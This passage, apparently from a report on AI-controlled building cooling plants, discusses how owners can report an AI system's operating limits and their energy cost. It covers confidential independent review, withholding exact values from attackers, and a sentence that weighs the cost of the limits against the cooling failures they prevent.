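The European Union's AI Act will impose duties on "high-risk" systems, including some used in critical infrastructure. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reported. They would probably not apply to an ordinary office building's cooling plant.

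For now, the most practical way to get a comparable report is to write the checklist into the vendor contract. The owners should do this before the trial, while neither side knows which figures will look good.

### Objections to publishing the limits and their cost

Owners may worry that a list of limits would help competitors or attackers. A vendor's limits reflect what it has learned from other customers, and an attacker who knew exactly when the AI hands control back to the fixed rules might try to trigger that on purpose. CISA and its partners similarly warn that attackers could use a plant's operating data, if it is collected in one place, to plan more targeted damage.

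These are good reasons to withhold the exact values, but readers don't need them to compare modes. The public version could state that the narrow limits reduce two temperature caps and raise the minimum number of chillers. An independent reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement would see the full lists and the raw logs. The reviewer would confirm in writing that each mode ran under the limits described, that no days were missing, and that the published figures follow from the data.

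The report should mark the missing values as withheld and list who has seen them. CONSORT-AI similarly lets researchers keep their code private but requires them to state any restrictions on access to it. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, so they need to know who that is and who paid for the review. Withholding the values also keeps engineers at other plants from seeing details that might have helped them set their own limits.

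The other common objection is that a published cost will create pressure to loosen the limits. In the constructed plant, the estimated 5 to 12 points come to $5,000 to $12,000 a month. Managers would see that cost on every monthly bill, but they wouldn't see any cooling failures the limits prevented.

Keeping the cost secret wouldn't remove the pressure, because people would use whatever figure they had. At this plant, that would be the AI's forecast of a 30% saving, which makes the cost of the limits look as high as the estimates allow. A careful measurement could show that the cost is lower, which would make the limits easier to defend. It could also show that one limit has a high cost and protects nothing, in which case some pressure to change it would be healthy.

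An energy cost in dollars can easily seem more important than a risk that nobody has measured. Hopewell and colleagues require trial reports to balance benefits and harms when they interpret results, and a plant's report should do the same for its limits. It should state the harm in the same sentence as the cost, since the advertising experiment suggests that a correction lower down the page may have little effect. For the constructed plant, the sentence could be: "The narrow limits cost an estimated $5,000 to $12,000 a month, and would pay for themselves if they prevented one $2 million cooling failure every 14 to 33 years." The report should also name the safety engineers who must approve any change to the limits, so that the owners can't loosen them because of the cost alone.
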